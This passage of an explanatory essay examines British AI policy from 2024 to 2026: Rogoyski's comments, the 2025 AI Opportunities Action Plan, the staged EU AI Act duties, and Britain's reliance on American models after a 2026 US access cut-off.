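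On Smith's reading, the clause would give Britain some of the control over foreign developers that Rogoyski said it lacked in 2024. It would still be narrower than the law Labour promised that year, because it depends on a connection with essential services and mainly concerns cyber security. The government also planned to consult industry and then set the detailed rules through secondary legislation, which ministers make under an Act and Parliament can rarely change. Developers would therefore have to wait longer to learn their exact duties.

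A month later, a group of MPs asked for much more. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. The government could not insist on seeing a model before its release, companies did not have to report incidents, and nobody had the power to stop a dangerous deployment. The MPs recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They praised the AI Security Institute but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that a company would act when the institute disagreed with it about a model's safety.

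The committee also noted that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could address this by making safety duties a condition of offering a model in Britain, as the EU does for its own market. Developers might then withhold their best models from Britain, where businesses and the government increasingly need them for cyber defence. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so a new one could raise its figure, but the EU's figure was only four percentage points higher under much heavier rules.

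## The 2025 Action Plan, and how far Britain depends on the United States and Europe

Rogoyski has pointed out several times that foreign companies develop nearly all frontier AI. When he wrote in February 2024 that Britain lacked sovereign control, he meant that its regulators struggled to enforce rules on these companies. In his January 2025 essay, he was more concerned with supply and the danger of relying on overseas technologies "over which we have no control".

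Regulating foreign AI developers and securing Britain's supply of AI need different remedies. Parliament can set conditions for foreign developers who sell in Britain, but it cannot make them sell there. British data centres and models would make the supply more secure, but they wouldn't give a regulator any new power over OpenAI or Google. Rogoyski did not separate the two problems in his short comments.

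### His comparisons of spending

In the February 2024 comment, Rogoyski also illustrated Britain's weakness by comparing the £100 million that ministers were "proud to announce" with the similar amount that Mistral, a French AI company, had raised within four weeks of its formation. Mistral did raise €105 million (about £90 million) in June 2023, when it was about a month old.

Rogoyski was wrong to say that each of the large American AI companies spent more on research and development than British government and industry combined. British businesses alone spent about £50 billion on R&D in 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $45 billion for 2023, or roughly £37 billion. Amazon reported more, but its figure includes the cost of running its technology infrastructure. He may have meant only AI research, which would make the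 claim much more plausible, but he didn't say so.

The £100 million also had a quite different purpose from Mistral's money. According to PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, it came from existing funds. It included the £10 million for regulators and nearly £90 million for nine university research hubs and a partnership with the US on responsible AI. None of it was meant to build a rival to GPT-4. The well over £1 billion that the Conservatives had separately promised for public computing would have been a fairer comparison, though Labour shelved £1.3 billion of those projects in August 2024.

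His broader point, that Britain had to spend "substantially more just to stay in the game", still holds despite these corrections. Woodward and Rogoyski reported in 2026 that private AI investment in the US had reached $285.9 billion the previous year.

### The Action Plan and his essay

The UK's Labour government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised the government, wrote its 50 recommendations. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) describes three pillars. The first covers computing power, data and skills. Clifford recommended that the government increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, create "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity sooner, and open more public data to researchers and companies. Under the second pillar, public services would try out AI tools and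 buy the successful ones on a large scale. Under the third, a new unit would invest in British AI companies to give the country a stake in the most advanced technology.

Clifford's proposals on regulation were mostly about growth. He wanted regulators to have more money for AI expertise and to report each year on how they had helped AI innovation in their sectors. He also recommended changing copyright law to make it easier to train models on published work. He did not propose safety duties for frontier developers.

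Rogoyski's essay appeared the next day and said the government had "picked up wholesale" Clifford's recommendations. Ministers had accepted nearly all of them, but The Independent noted that they only "partially agreed" to one on easier visas for AI specialists. Rogoyski welcomed the more interventionist approach and the support for homegrown, or "sovereign", AI. He also liked the ambition to make the government an "intelligent customer", because its combined buying power could attract investment. A hospital trust buying software alone has to accept more or less whatever terms the supplier offers, while the whole NHS can insist on seeing test results. But he warned that public procurement was "highly fragmented" and would need much better coordination.

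He thought AI was no "silver bullet" for productivity in public services, which would also have to train staff, plan for changes in their workforce and alter how they worked. He suggested going further than Clifford by supporting the industries, companies and jobs that AI affected most. He pointed out that past efforts to improve maths and computer science teaching had run short of teachers. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds raised a similar worry in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions. Clifford wanted tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, but the flagship scholarship programme would train 100 students, and a PhD takes about four years.

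On medical data, Rogoyski wanted assurances that patients' privacy would be protected and the value of the data "returned to us as citizens". If a company trained a diagnostic system on NHS scans and then sold it to the NHS at full price, taxpayers who had already paid for the scans would pay again for the product. The NHS could ask for a discount, a royalty or a share in the company, but Rogoyski did not say which he preferred. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute raised the related problem of consent, since earlier schemes for sharing medical data had provoked a public backlash.

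Finally, he asked for detailed roadmaps and "clear, measurable benchmarks for success" in skills, infrastructure and public-sector adoption. He did not repeat his call from the previous year for early legislation, but the essay was about a plan for growth, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

### What the government delivered

The plan's clearest target was a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing capacity, and the government has made good progress towards it. In its one-year report, published on 29 January 2026, it said that capacity had grown from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). Most of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the Conservatives had commissioned. Labour has committed £2 billion to the expansion. In April 2026 its Sovereign AI Unit began investing £500 million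 in British firms, and a £750 million national supercomputer is due in 2030.

Private projects have been less reliable. An opinion article in The National (2026) complained in April that the Essex site where the British company Nscale was supposed to switch on a supercomputer later that year was still a scaffolding yard. Much of the private money is American. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists pledges of up to £2 billion from the chip company AMD and £2 billion from its rival Nvidia. In *Pia Hüsch responds to UK AI infrastructure investments*, Hüsch concluded that "without US funding, the UK cannot fulfil its own tech ambitions".

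Britain may not control data centres built there with foreign money. Researchers at the University of Oxford estimate that the country hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. The rest could become unusable if its foreign owners or their governments restricted access. By this measure, a growth zone full of American-owned servers does little for the independence that Rogoyski wanted.

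The government has partly met his other requests. In January 2026 it enlarged a training scheme with technology companies that aims to give 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030, and it set up a unit to study AI's effect on jobs. Neither provides the help for particular industries that he had suggested. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, have also promised up to £600 million for a service that will give approved researchers one secure route to health data. This should help with privacy, but it doesn't settle how the public will share in the profits.

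Measures to loosen regulation have progressed further than measures to tighten it, though some of the loosening has also stalled. The bill to relax rules for companies testing AI products largely follows Clifford's recommendation. But his copyright reform stalled after strong opposition from writers, musicians and publishers. The frontier AI bill, which was Labour's promise rather than Clifford's, never appeared.

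Some people doubt that sovereign AI is a sensible goal. In City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*, the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg called the British debate "slightly dishonest" and said that "no one in their right mind" would train a large language model in the UK. Clegg used to work for Meta and sits on Nscale's board, so he has an interest in data centres that run other people's models. He also overstated his case, since a group of British firms was building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI for release in late 2026, though it is not meant to compete with the best American models. By contrast, *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (Turobov, 2025) argued for building domestic capacity, partly through rules on what the public sector buys.

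### Following Europe

In his February 2024 comment to the Science Media Centre, Rogoyski predicted that after a couple of years' delay Britain would "probably have no choice" but to regulate AI as the US and Europe did. Grouping the two made sense at the time, because the EU was finishing its AI Act and Biden's order on safety tests was in force. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a similar argument to PoliticsHome that week, saying standards were converging under the EU's law and Britain was "getting left behind". Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, replied that the EU was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed.

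The US and the EU have since diverged on AI regulation. The EU's AI Act is binding but takes effect in stages, and legislators have postponed some of the most important duties because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready.

| Date | What takes effect under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
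| August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine those developers |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts (originally August 2027) |

The postponement lends some support to Clark's warning, but it doesn't release British companies from the Act, which covers anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act's structure comes from European product safety law, which works the same way. A British toymaker, for example, has to meet EU safety rules to sell in France, whatever the rules are in Britain.

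Suppose a company in Leeds sells a bank in Dublin software that scores loan applicants. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. From December 2027 the company will have to check its training data for bias, keep technical records, test the software's accuracy and design it so that the bank's staff can understand and overrule a score. It must also declare that the product meets the rules, put a CE mark on it, enter it in an EU database and appoint a representative inside the EU. After the sale it has to monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents. If it breaks these rules, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small company).

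If the company sells the same software to a bank in Manchester, British data protection, equality and financial law applies to that sale, but none of those duties do. The company could keep a separate version for Britain, but it would probably be cheaper to sell everyone the version it has already tested and documented. British borrowers would then benefit from a European law on which their MPs had no vote. The benefit would be only partial, because British regulators could not enforce the EU's rules or demand the records that the company keeps for European authorities.

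Rogoyski's forecast has been reasonably accurate for exporters like this one, but not for Parliament, which has copied neither the Act's risk categories nor its duties for general-purpose models. A British company that sells only at home can largely ignore both.

In his November 2023 comment on the Bletchley summit, he had mentioned a concern in Europe that the Act would put European AI companies at a disadvantage. He added that "not everyone agrees" and did not take a side. American companies have to follow the same rules when they sell in Europe, so the Act gives them no direct advantage there. But a small European company usually starts in its home market and has to pay for compliance from the beginning, while an American one can grow at home first.

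Rogoyski was more interested in what he called a "throwaway line" by Věra Jourová, who had said that the EU would give companies developing AI free use of powerful computers. He thought this could be "a major draw for talent". The EU opened its public supercomputers to AI start-ups in 2024 and now plans four or five much larger centres with about 100,000 processors each. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the EU will have to import the chips and that European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. By comparison, they say one site run by the American company SpaceXAI has about 550,000 processors.

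### Depending on the United States

Following the American approach means something very different now than it did in early 2024. After Trump revoked Biden's order, Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) described the new administration's attitude to regulation as comparatively "brakes-off". In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration still opposed robust regulation in late 2026. Britain, which also has no general law on frontier AI, now looks more like the US than the EU. But ministers got there mainly by abandoning their own bill, and Rogoyski had expected other countries' rules to fill the gap.

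The US government has nevertheless been willing to control who may use American models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic in a letter of 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved institutions and partners. Social Cyber noted that an executive order had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" a few weeks before the letter, and that the US had not consulted its allies.

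British users lost access along with everyone else. A UK frontier AI law would not have helped them, because it could only have restricted what Anthropic offered in Britain. Rogoyski's worry about sovereign control included this risk of losing supply, and he and Woodward wrote their August 2026 paper about it.

They recommend that Britain invest in inference, which means running a model that somebody else has already trained, rather than build its own frontier model. On current trends, a single training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a frontier training cluster draws about 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI. For tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, a government could keep copies of open-weight models on its own computers for sensitive work. Hospitals or power companies could then switch to a somewhat weaker model if an American one became unavailable.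 They also want important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to rehearse switching between them.

This ambition is narrower and more affordable than "sovereign AI" may suggest. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the US was considering restrictions on them. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that if allies had to follow suit, the same government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback. Storing the models in advance would reduce this risk, though stored copies fall behind as new models come out.

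Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the June cut-off may have been an aberration, since it lasted less than three weeks for the more widely used model. They still expect governments to use the power again now that one government has shown it works. One case can't establish that they will, but a backup for essential services seems worth having even if another cut-off is fairly unlikely.

Their paper also contains Rogoyski's most recent published view of European regulation. He and Woodward advise the US and China to legislate on uses of frontier AI that need state control, and they cite the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems as an early example. They also appear to credit the Act with separate controls for defence and national security, but it exempts AI used exclusively for those purposes. They don't say whether Britain should adopt a similar law.

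For Britain's relations with the US, they recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance warning and exceptions for allies. Their own account of satellite navigation shows the weakness of such promises. They say Europe spent billions on its Galileo system because the US could cut off GPS in a crisis, and conclude that even a friendly state's assurances "are never fully credible". A guarantee might still give British users a few weeks' notice, long enough to move essential services to a backup.
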